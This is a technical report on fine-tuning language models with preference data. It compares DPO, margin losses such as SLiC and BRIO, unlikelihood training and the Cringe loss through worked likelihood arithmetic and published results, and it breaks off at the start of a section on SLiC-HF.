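# Contrastive preference losses on response likelihoods, compared with DPO and unlikelihood training

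## Preference pairs and the likelihood of a response

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The trained model can continue any document but does not reliably answer questions the way people want, so developers train it further, often on comparisons in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to these comparisons, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler group of methods omits the reward model and directly adjusts the probabilities that the language model gives to the two answers.

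Margin losses push the likelihood of the better answer above that of the worse one by a set amount. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is similar, but measures both likelihoods relative to those of a frozen copy of the model. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. All three take probability away from text that is often good English. The form of the loss affects how closely the model matches the preference labels and how much fluency it loses.

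### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model writes a response one token at a time. Given the prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁…y_T₋₁)

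Here π stands for the model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log π(y|x), which is the log-likelihood of the response. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09, and its log-likelihood is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Log-likelihood is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

No token has a probability above one, so an extra token can never raise the sum of log-probabilities. Long answers therefore tend to have much lower log-likelihoods than short ones, even when each token is unsurprising. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, removes this effect of length. The three-token answer has a perplexity of 2.2, about what a model would get if it picked evenly between two tokens at every step.

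### Fine-tuning on good answers alone

The simplest further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-likelihood of example responses. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same as in the original training, except that developers mask the prompt so that only the response tokens count. At each position, the update raises the score of the example's token and lowers the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probability, whether a token is a harmless synonym or the start of a terrible answer. Because the model uses the same parameters for all text, training on one answer also raises the likelihood of similar answers.

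Bad answers to a prompt are very similar to good ones. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers became more likely than their preferred counterparts. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers also raised both likelihoods in Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B and left the difference between them near zero, while DPO produced a clear difference.

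The contrast between two answers can carry information that the better answer alone lacks. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from weaker models. SFT on the better answer of each pair cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5, a small gain, but 8.4 points above the SFT result.

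Their toy experiment shows the mechanism more plainly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response before training, and the experimenters varied the number of headings in the training answers:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
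| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings against 3 | 6.1 |

SFT reduced the number of headings towards three, because the model already wrote more than that. DPO increased the number, following the direction of the difference between the responses in each pair. The pairs set no limit on this increase, so it went far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading.

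SFT did work when the examples had more headings than the model's own answers, and *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* found little difference between SFT and DPO when the best answers were already likely under the starting model. The contrast helps when the model has to stop doing something. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice that drifts away from the user's goal, tested the open model OLMo-2 7B at successive stages of training. On one family of test questions, the failure rate was 52.3% both before and after SFT, and 13.8% after DPO. The two training stages also used different data, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the loss function.

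### The preference pair and the likelihood gap

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y+ and a dispreferred response y−. Much of the literature calls the two responses "chosen" and "rejected", or "winning" and "losing". Developers either sample both responses from the model being trained or take them from an existing dataset. The label only ranks the two responses relative to each other, so y+ may be poor and y− may be nearly as good.

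The quantity that margin losses and DPO act on is the likelihood gap:

gap = log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x)

A positive gap means that the model gives y+ the higher probability. Two invented pairs make the arithmetic concrete.

| | Pair A, y+ | Pair A, y− | Pair B, y+ | Pair B, y− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| Log-likelihood (nats) | −22 | −20 | −18 | −24 |
| Average per token | −1.1 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
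| Perplexity | 3.0 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Pair A has a gap of −2, so the model makes the worse answer about seven times as likely as the better one. Pair B has a gap of +6, so the better answer is about 400 times as likely as the worse one. Averaging the log-likelihoods per token reverses both rankings. The better answer in pair A is more predictable per token and has the lower total likelihood only because it is twice as long, while the better answer in pair B has the higher total likelihood largely because it is short.

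### Rewards, the reference model and KL divergence

To get from a label to a loss, most of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden reward r and makes the probability of a preference a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

P(y+ preferred to y−) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by one, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by two, it has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that giving each response a single reward assumes that all responses can be ranked consistently. Real judges,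 however, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

If the reward is the model's own log-likelihood, the difference in rewards equals the likelihood gap, and the probability that the judge prefers y+ is 12% for pair A and 99.8% for pair B. But this reward would penalize an answer for every extra token and for being unusual in any way.

A reference model offers a way round this. It is a frozen model, usually the one that came out of SFT, and it supplies a baseline for how likely each response was before preference training. RLHF uses it to keep the trained model from wandering off. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Tang and colleagues define the divergence as

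KL(π, π_ref) = the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses y sampled from π

The KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model is zero when the two models agree on the probability of every response. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference model gives 50% each and the trained model 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

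DPO derives its loss from this same objective. The KL divergence in that objective is an average over everything the trained model might write, but a preference dataset typically holds two responses per prompt. Tang and colleagues show that the restraint a loss can impose on the model through such a dataset differs in general from the KL divergence.

### One form for many losses

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write a wide range of preference losses in one form, the average over all pairs of

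ℓ(log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x)) = ℓ(gap)

They require ℓ to be convex, nonnegative, and decreasing around the gap at which training starts, so that a lower loss means a wider gap. A reference model, if there is one, only adds an offset inside ℓ. Because the reference is frozen, its gap on each pair is fixed, and the loss becomes a function of gap − gap_ref. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) uses this to convert any single-model loss into one with a reference, by subtracting the reference model's log ratio.

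The remaining choice is the shape of ℓ. The table gives four shapes, with no reference model, a margin of 1 and all scale factors set to 1.

| Shape | ℓ(gap) | Push on the gap | Loss on pair A (gap −2) | Loss on pair B (gap +6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −gap | Constant, never stops | 2 | −6 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − gap) | Constant, stops at the margin | 3 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−gap)) | Fades but never stops | 2.13 | 0.002 |
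| Squared | (gap − 1)² | Shrinks to zero at the margin, then reverses | 9 | 25 |

All four shapes widen the gap of pair A. On pair B, the linear loss widens the gap as strongly as on pair A, the hinge has no effect, the logistic loss has almost none, and the squared loss pulls the gap back from 6 towards 1. The linear loss has no lower bound, so it falls outside the conditions of Razin and colleagues. DPO uses the logistic shape, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge, and IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the squared shape. Tang and colleagues add that when a model can separate all the pairs, a logistic loss keeps driving the gap towards infinity. Tang and colleagues also write SLiC with a reference model inside the hinge. This report uses the version without it, as do Razin and colleagues and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

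DPO normally starts training from the reference model, so gap − gap_ref starts at zero for every pair, whether the raw gap is −2 or +6. Suppose the reference model has the gaps in the table. A hinge with the offset gap_ref and a margin of 1 is then satisfied for pair A at a raw gap of −1, where the model still assigns a higher likelihood to the worse answer, while pair B needs a raw gap of +7.

By the chain rule, the gradient on a pair is always ℓ′(gap) · (∇log π(y+|x) − ∇log π(y−|x)). The shape of ℓ and the reference model change the size of ℓ′(gap) and sometimes its sign. Unlikelihood training does not fit this form, because its term acts on the probability of each unwanted token without comparing it to anything in y+.

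### Fluency and preference fit

Preference fit is how well the trained model agrees with the labels, and the gap measures it directly. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive gap, so pair B counts as correct and pair A does not. Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's output to a baseline's, and it is the only one of these measures that depends on what the model writes.

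Fluency is harder to measure. Perplexity on ordinary text is the usual rough measure. Another is the absolute log-likelihood of y+, since the model should be able to produce y+. Both can miss a model that gets stuck repeating itself, so repetition has to be checked separately in generated text.

Preference training can hurt fluency. *SLIME* (2026) observes that the rejected response y− is often fluent and partly correct, so lowering its likelihood sharply can make the model lose valid syntax or reasoning patterns. *ECHO* (2026) notes the irony that unlikelihood training lowers the probability of unwanted tokens to reduce repetition, yet lowering the probability of rejected responses in preference optimisation can lead to repetition.

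A loss of the form ℓ(gap) does not prevent the preferred response from becoming less likely, because subtracting the same amount from both log-likelihoods leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose training lowers the log-likelihood of the preferred response in pair A from −22 to −30, and that of the rejected response from −20 to −40. The gap rises from −2 to +10 and the hinge loss falls from 3 to 0, but the preferred response becomes about 3,000 times less likely and its perplexity rises from 3.0 to 4.5. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, about which the label contains no information.

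This happens in practice, though not always, and Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement. In the experiments of *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, DPO lowered both likelihoods in Pythia-1.4B, but in Mistral-7B, on a different dataset, it raised the likelihood of y+ and lowered that of y−.

The gap alone does not distinguish these two outcomes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore reports the change in the log-likelihood of preferred responses separately from the change in the gap. For pair A's move to −30 and −40, these changes would be −8 and +12 nats.

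## Unlikelihood training: lowering the probability of bad tokens

Unlikelihood training began as a remedy for repetition in generated text. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on Wikipedia articles in the ordinary way. They then had it continue passages by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. About 43% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. One continuation, of a sentence about the languages in a song, repeated the word "Portuguese" until the end.

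Unlikelihood training adds a penalty on particular tokens the developer does not want, such as the token that starts a loop. Ordinary training does not single out that token.

### The loss and its candidate sets

At each position, the developer chooses a set C of unwanted tokens, which Welleck and colleagues call negative candidates. The loss at that position is

−α Σ log(1 − p(c)) − log p(target), with the sum over the tokens c in C

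Here p(c) is the probability the model gives to token c after the preceding text, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The second term is the usual likelihood loss on the true next token. Since 1 − p(c) is the probability that the model writes any token other than c, the penalty is a likelihood loss for "not c". It is zero when p(c) is zero, 0.69 when p(c) is 0.5 and 4.6 when p(c) is 0.99.

In the token-level version, the negative candidates are all the tokens that have already appeared in the passage, except the true next token, so no annotation is needed. Lowering their probability discourages repeats and also common words, because common words appear in almost any preceding text.

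The token-level version uses only human text as context, but the loops arise when the model continues its own text. In the sequence-level version, the model therefore continues a 50-token prefix for 100 tokens, and each token that belongs to a repeated word sequence becomes the only candidate for the penalty at its position. Despite its name, this loss is still a sum of penalties on single tokens and doesn't use the probability of the whole sequence.

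### How the loss moves the scores

Take one unwanted token with probability p, and let r = p/(1 − p) be its odds. A step of gradient descent changes the scores that go into the softmax in proportion to these amounts:

- target token, with probability p*: 1 − p*(1 − αr)
- unwanted token: −(1 + α)p
- any other token j: −p_j(1 − αr)

With α = 0 these are the updates of ordinary training. An invented vocabulary of four tokens shows the difference.

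| Token | Probability | Likelihood loss alone | With the penalty, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.20 | +0.80 | +1.10 |
| Unwanted | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| Other | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.075 |
| Other | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.025 |

The penalty doubles the downward push on the unwanted token and strengthens the upward push on the target. It also raises the scores of the other tokens, which would otherwise fall, when αr exceeds 1, which means when p exceeds 1/(1 + α). This threshold is 0.5 for α = 1 and about 0.91 for α = 0.1. Above it, some of the probability taken from the unwanted token goes to other tokens that were already likely under the model, and the loss doesn't measure whether those tokens are good alternatives.

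### Minimising −log(1 − p) and minimising log p

A more obvious way to discourage a token would be to run supervised fine-tuning in reverse and minimise log p. Both losses lower p, but their forces behave in opposite ways. The derivative of p with respect to the token's own score is p(1 − p). The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and the derivative of log p is 1/p. Multiplying gives the push on the score:

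- minimising −log(1 − p) pushes the score down with force p
- minimising log p pushes the score down with force 1 − p

| Probability of the token | Force from −log(1 − p) | Force from log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

At a probability of 0.5, log p and the unlikelihood loss have equally large gradients. At 0.001, the gradient of log p is 999 times as large, even though the model would hardly ever write the token. Unlikelihood training has almost stopped lowering the probability by then, and its loss can't fall below zero, whereas log p has no lower limit. Reducing a token's probability from 0.001 to one in a million lowers log p by 6.9, about as much as reducing it from near certainty to 0.001, but only the reduction from near certainty would noticeably change the text.

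The names can mislead here. The paper that introduced DPO includes a baseline called "unlikelihood", but that baseline minimises log π(y−|x).

Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, calculates how the penalty's gradient shrinks as unwanted tokens become less likely, and measures the effect in training. When the unwanted tokens at a position have a combined probability m, the gradient of −log(1 − m) with respect to the token scores has a total size of 2m. Half of this lowers the scores of the unwanted tokens and half raises the scores of the rest. Zhang fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-parameter model to translate sentences into a formal notation for meaning, and penalised tokens that would break the notation's rules. After a tenth of the training, the penalty had raised the score on development data by 3.6 to 11.0 points, depending on the amount of training data. The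 advantage then shrank. With little training data, the likelihood loss alone cut the probability of rule-breaking tokens from 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training, which left very little probability for the penalty to remove.

### Why the penalty works on tokens and not on responses

Preference data labels whole responses, but penalising the probability of the whole dispreferred response with −log(1 − π(y−|x)) has very little effect. The gradient of this loss is π/(1 − π) times ∇log π(y−|x), where π is short for π(y−|x). The dispreferred response in pair A has a log-likelihood of −20 nats, or a probability of about 2 in a billion, so the gradient is about two billionths of the gradient from minimising log π(y−|x). Nearly every response of more than a few words is this improbable, even if the model gives that type of response all the time, because there are so many ways to word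 an answer.

The ten tokens of that response have an average log-probability of −2, so a typical token has a probability of about 0.135. A penalty on each token pushes with about that much force, tens of millions of times more than a penalty on the whole response.

But a penalty on every token also lowers the probability of harmless ones. The unlikelihood loss pushes harder on more probable tokens, so it is gentle on rare tokens but strongly penalises ordinary grammar. Suppose that in the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the model gives "of" a probability of 0.99 after "The capital" and gives "Sydney" 0.3. Unlikelihood training pushes "of" down with force 0.99 and "Sydney" with force 0.3, whereas minimising log p would push them down with forces 0.01 and 0.7.

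Only the likelihood loss on good text can repair this. If the right answer begins with the same words, that loss pushes "of" up with force 1 − p. When good and bad answers contain the token equally often in the same context, the two forces balance where 1 − p = αp, so the probability settles at 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, the model would write "of" after "The capital" only half the time. With α = 0.01, the probability settles at 0.99, which does little harm, but the penalty on "Sydney" is also a hundred times weaker than with α = 1.

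Unlikelihood training doesn't need paired responses, and the bad text can come from different prompts than the good text. It has no reference model, so it doesn't need to keep a second model in memory or measure how far the trained model has moved from a reference. To protect fluency, it relies on the likelihood term and on the penalty shrinking as bad tokens become less likely.

### Results on repetition

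Welleck and colleagues tested the loss on Wikipedia text with a 16-layer model, small by today's standards. With greedy decoding on the test set, the results were:

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

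The token-level penalty raised perplexity by about 5%. The sequence-level penalty removed more repetition without raising perplexity, after only 1,500 fine-tuning updates. A likely reason is that it penalises only tokens the model has repeated, while the token-level penalty applies to most of the distinct tokens that came before, at every position of good text. Crowdworkers found continuations from the model with both penalties more natural than those from the likelihood model in 41 of 50 comparisons. The model with only the token-level penalty won 17 of 30, which could easily be chance.

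The method also worked on the pre-trained model GPT-2, where the sequence-level penalty cut repeats from 50.6% to 4.2%. Perplexity fell from 20.75 to 18.49, and Welleck and colleagues describe language modelling quality as maintained. However, GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same articles with the likelihood loss alone reached 15.82. Compared with that run, the penalty seems to have raised perplexity by up to 2.7 points, although the two runs had different stopping rules.

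Another test bears on the problem of harmless tokens. The experimenters penalised a random tenth of the tokens in the model's own continuations, rather than targeting repeats. Repeats fell from 42.9% to 25.3% on the validation set, and perplexity did not rise. Nearly half the text was repetition, so a random choice would often land on a repeat, and the result doesn't show that the choice of tokens is unimportant. Penalising the actual repeats reduced them to 13.0%. When the experimenters penalised a random 90% of the tokens, greedy continuations were as repetitive as before and used only half as many different words.

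Bad tokens are easy to identify for repetition but hard to identify for many other faults. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, therefore combined unlikelihood training with reinforcement learning, using a reward for the whole continuation equal to one minus the share of repeated sequences. On the small version of GPT-2 with greedy decoding, the repetition rate was 5.6% with unlikelihood training alone and between 0.5% and 0.9% with the combination, at about the same perplexity. The reward could come from any score for a finished text, such as a toxicity classifier's, but they tested only repetition.

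### Contradictions and overused words in dialogue

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, brought the method closer to preference training by applying it to whole bad replies. They used Dialogue NLI, a collection of sentence pairs from chats in which speakers play a persona. Each pair is labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral towards it, or contradicts it. They trained the model with the likelihood loss on about 310,000 pairs where the second sentence followed or was neutral, and with the unlikelihood penalty on every token of the second sentence in 110,000 contradictions.

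| Measure | Likelihood baseline | Unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradicting replies | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Perplexity of replies that follow, from the same chat | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Perplexity of replies that follow, from other chats | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Neutral reply more likely than contradicting one | 18% | 78% |
| Perplexity on ordinary dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 |

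Before unlikelihood training, contradictions were more likely than neutral replies, probably because a contradiction reuses the words of the sentence it contradicts. Afterwards, the average contradicting token was about 20 times less likely. The effect depended on the context as well as the sentence. The reply "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 after a statement that the speaker dislikes running, but 3.1 after a statement that the speaker likes it.

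General perplexity rose only slightly, but consistent replies from other chats, which resemble the contradictions in subject and wording, became considerably less likely. The comparison also overstates the penalty's effect, because the baseline had not trained on Dialogue NLI, and some of the improvement may come from the 310,000 good pairs. The effect was smaller with full conversations as context. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model preferred the neutral reply 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%.

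In another experiment, Li and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty, α. The dialogue model overused common words, so they penalised each token in its output according to how much more often the model used it than people do. They scaled each word's penalty by the word's frequency, which made the penalties small, so the values of α are large.

| α | Share of common words | Perplexity | Word overlap with human replies (F1) |
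|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 49.1% | 11.4 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 48.3% | 11.4 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 11.9 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 43.0% | 12.5 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 39.9% | 14.4 | 0.174 |
| Human replies | 40.0% | – | – |

The model matched the human rate of common words only at the largest α, where perplexity was 26% above the baseline. A moderate penalty raised perplexity only slightly, but it closed less than half of the gap between the model's rate and the human rate.

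### The Cringe loss and its pairwise version

Unlikelihood training says which token is wrong but not which token should replace it. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, let the model itself suggest the replacement. For each token of a bad response, the method samples another token from the model's top few predictions and applies the loss

log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt))

where s_bad and s_alt are the scores of the two tokens. Good text gets the usual likelihood loss, and a weight α again balances the two. The Cringe term pushes the bad token down and the sampled alternative up with the same force, p_bad/(p_bad + p_alt), and leaves all other scores alone.

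The force therefore depends on the bad token's probability relative to its rival's, not on its absolute probability. Suppose the model gives twenty continuations a probability of 5% each, and one of them is bad. Unlikelihood training pushes it down with force 0.05, and the Cringe loss with force 0.5. The stronger push helps in open conversation, where no single word is very probable. But the Cringe loss also pushes down harmless tokens. A correct "of" with probability 0.99 gets a push of nearly 1, and the loss raises an inferior alternative in its place. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model good enough to produce reasonable replacements.

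In experiments comparing unlikelihood training with the Cringe loss, a chatbot with 400 million parameters gave safe replies to toxic prompts 59.4% of the time before either kind of training, 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after one round with the Cringe loss. The corresponding figures for avoiding contradictions were 79.3%, 92.3% and 95.3%. Neither method reduced the overlap between the chatbot's replies and human replies in ordinary chat. A second round of Cringe training, on the model's own replies as labelled by a classifier, raised the rate of safe replies to 99.9%. The same classifier produced the safety scores, which favours the second round, but a separate toxicity checker gave similar results.

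Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted the loss to preference pairs by multiplying it by a gate:

gate = σ((b − gap)/τ)

loss = gate × (−log π(y+|x) + α × Cringe loss on y−)

b sets the likelihood gap at which the gate closes, and τ sets how gradually it closes. With b = 0 and τ = 1, the gate is 0.88 for pair A, whose gap is −2, and 0.002 for pair B, whose gap is +6, so training concentrates on pair A. However, the code in the appendix computes the gap from average log-likelihoods per token. This changes the gate to 0.29 for pair A and 0.62 for pair B, so pair B gets the larger weight.

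The gate sets a weight, but gradients also flow through it. The easiest way to close it is to widen the gap, which lowers log π(y−|x) directly. The pairwise loss therefore restores some of the effect of minimising log p, but only while the gate is partly open. When Xu and colleagues replaced the smooth gate with a hard switch, which passes no gradient, the win rate on the AlpacaFarm benchmark fell from 52.0% to 47.8%. AlpacaFarm uses language models to judge answers to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model.

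All the models in the comparison started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT:

| Method | Win rate, one round | Win rate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cringe loss without pairing | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe loss | 52.0% | 54.7% |

The paper's main comparison is 54.7% against 50.2% for DPO, but much of that gap comes from the second round. With equal rounds, the lead over DPO is 1.8 points after one round and 1.1 after two. The sampling error of a single run on 805 prompts is about 1.8 points, so the lead is tentative even with three runs per method. The advantage of pairing is clearer, at 6 to 7 points on the same preference data. Xu and colleagues used no reference model or KL penalty and saw no degradation without them. They also found that α worked best between 0.005 and 0.01, so nearly all the weight was on the likelihood of the preferred response.

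### Unlikelihood training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved unlikelihood training from general preference data to cases where a developer can identify the bad tokens. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that recognises toxic language without producing it. They continued pre-training the open model OLMo 1B on four billion tokens that included toxic Reddit posts. One version applied the unlikelihood penalty to the most toxic sentences, and another kept toxic sentences in the context but applied no loss to them.

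Both versions improved recognition and kept toxic output low, but the penalty raised perplexity on harmless Reddit posts from 17.14 to 17.91, while perplexity on the general training corpus was practically identical. As in the dialogue experiments, the penalty harmed the model's predictions of good text that resembled the bad text, and perplexity on general text did not reveal the harm. The penalty was also sensitive to labelling errors. When Wang and colleagues extended it to sentences that were only possibly toxic, the model got slightly worse.

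In mathematical reasoning, the bad text is a worked solution with a wrong final answer. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) penalised wrong solutions to which the model gave a high likelihood, which suits a loss whose strength depends on p. The penalty was meant to keep a range of solutions available to the model for later reinforcement learning, and its contribution was small. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.2% on six benchmarks after ordinary SFT, 26.2% after SFT on correct solutions to which it had given a low likelihood, and 25.6% with the penalty added. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 29.0% with the penalty and 28.4% without it. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered the average before reinforcement learning from 38.8% to 37.0%.

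A wrong solution is mostly ordinary language and often contains correct algebra, so penalising every token in it would again penalise harmless ones. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) selects the tokens to penalise by comparing two prompts. A frozen copy of the model computes token probabilities for the solution under each prompt, one with the plain problem and one with an added instruction that encourages bad reasoning, such as acting as a careless reasoner. Only tokens that the bad instruction makes more likely are penalised, in proportion to the increase. The penalty is 1/(2 − p) instead of −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. Its gradient with respect to the token's score is p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which peaks when p is about two thirds and approaches zero as p approaches 1.

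This raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, an open model, by 7.5 points across seven mathematics benchmarks. But the method still needs a reference model. When Pei and colleagues removed the KL penalty towards the frozen copy, the model drifted and training collapsed after about 120 steps. The method also may not target reasoning flaws in particular, because irrelevant Wikipedia articles worked nearly as well as the careless instructions.

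Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of tokens more directly in *Pivot-SD*. They used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model that starts from a fully masked response and fills in the positions in any order. Their method picks the ten tokens per answer that most reduce the model's uncertainty about the positions still masked. It raises the likelihood of these pivot tokens in correct answers and applies the unlikelihood penalty to them in wrong answers.

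| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 75.1% |
| Pivots of correct answers only | 32.2% | 72.5% |
| Pivots of correct and wrong answers | 37.5% | 79.5% |
| Random tokens at the same steps, correct and wrong answers | 34.9% | 76.5% |
| All masked tokens at the same steps, correct and wrong answers | 35.0% | 74.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement on these two mathematics benchmarks appeared when wrong answers were added to the training, although the result for correct answers alone, unlike the other trained results, is not an average over three runs. Applying both losses to all masked tokens instead of only the pivots lowered the score by 2.5 points on MATH and 5.1 on GSM8K, where the model ended up slightly worse than before training.

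## Margin losses: making the preferred response more likely by a set amount

A margin loss acts on the gap between the two responses' likelihoods, so it stays at full strength even when both responses are very improbable, unlike an unlikelihood penalty on a whole response. The margin losses now used on preference pairs came from work on automatic summarisation, where a model's probabilities had been poor predictors of the quality of its summaries.

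### Ranking a model's own summaries

In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used BART, fine-tuned to summarise news, to write several summaries of each article. They scored these with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. BART gave the highest-scoring summary a higher probability than the lowest-scoring one only 54.8% of the time, barely above chance. Ordinary training raises the likelihood of the human summary and never compares two imperfect ones.

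BRIO adds that comparison. The model writes 16 candidates per article, ROUGE ranks them from 1 (best) to 16, and the loss is

Σ max(0, f(S_j) − f(S_i) + λ(j − i)), with the sum over all pairs in which S_i ranks above S_j

Here f(S) is the log-likelihood of a summary divided by a power of its length, and λ is the margin between neighbours in the ranking. The best candidate has to score λ higher than the second and 15λ higher than the last. Training raised the ranking accuracy to 79.6% and the ROUGE-1 score of the model's own summaries from 44.29 to 47.78. About 3% of the human summaries contained "click here", left over from web links, and BART had reproduced it in 96 of its summaries of the test articles. After BRIO training the phrase never appeared, probably because candidates that contained it rarely scored well.

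When trained with the ranking loss alone, the model lost the ability to write summaries, though it could still rank them. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary likelihood loss on the human summary and gave the ranking loss a weight of 100. The large weight partly offsets the smaller gradient that results from dividing by length. The ROUGE-1 score was 46.01 with a weight of 1 and 46.83 with a weight of 1,000.

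The ranking can come from any score. *BRIDO* (2025) uses the same loss but ranks candidates by their similarity to one another to reduce invented content.

### Sequence likelihood calibration

*Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version called SLiC, which doesn't divide by length, so the loss uses the raw likelihood gap. A fine-tuned model generates 15 candidates for each training input. Each candidate's score s measures its similarity to the human-written text and is computed from the model's internal representations. Zhao and colleagues compared four losses on four summarisation datasets.

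| Loss | Formula | Gain in ROUGE over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | max(0, β − gap) | 4.27% |
| Margin | max(0, β(s₊ − s₋) − gap) | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank | Sum over ranked pairs of max(0, β(j − i) − gap) | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | −Σ sᵢqᵢ | 3.47% |

Their rank loss is the hinge loss with a fixed margin β. Their margin loss requires a wider gap between the two candidates' likelihoods when the candidates differ more in quality. Their list-wise loss is the one used in BRIO.

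The expected-reward loss has no margin. In its formula, qᵢ is candidate i's share of the candidates' total probability, so the loss is lowest when the most similar candidate has all of that probability. With only two candidates, the force on the gap is q₊q₋(s₊ − s₋), which is largest when the two are equally likely and shrinks as the gap moves away from zero in either direction. If the similarity scores differ by 0.2, the force is 0.02 at pair A's gap of −2. At a gap of −20 it is less than a billionth, even though the less similar candidate is then far more likely. The hinge loss applies a force of 1 at both gaps.

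SLiC also reduced repetition, without anyone having to pick out the repeated tokens. The share of Reddit story summaries that contained an immediately repeated word or phrase fell from 0.90% to 0.12%. Calibrated models also no longer needed a length correction when generating text. Removing it lowered the fine-tuned model's ROUGE score by about 5% and the calibrated models' scores by about 0.1%.

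### SLiC-HF: the same loss on human preferences

ROUGE and similarity scores reward a model for imitating reference summaries, which are often not very good. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced them with human preferences. The loss for one pair is

max(0, δ − log π(y+|x) + log π(y−|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

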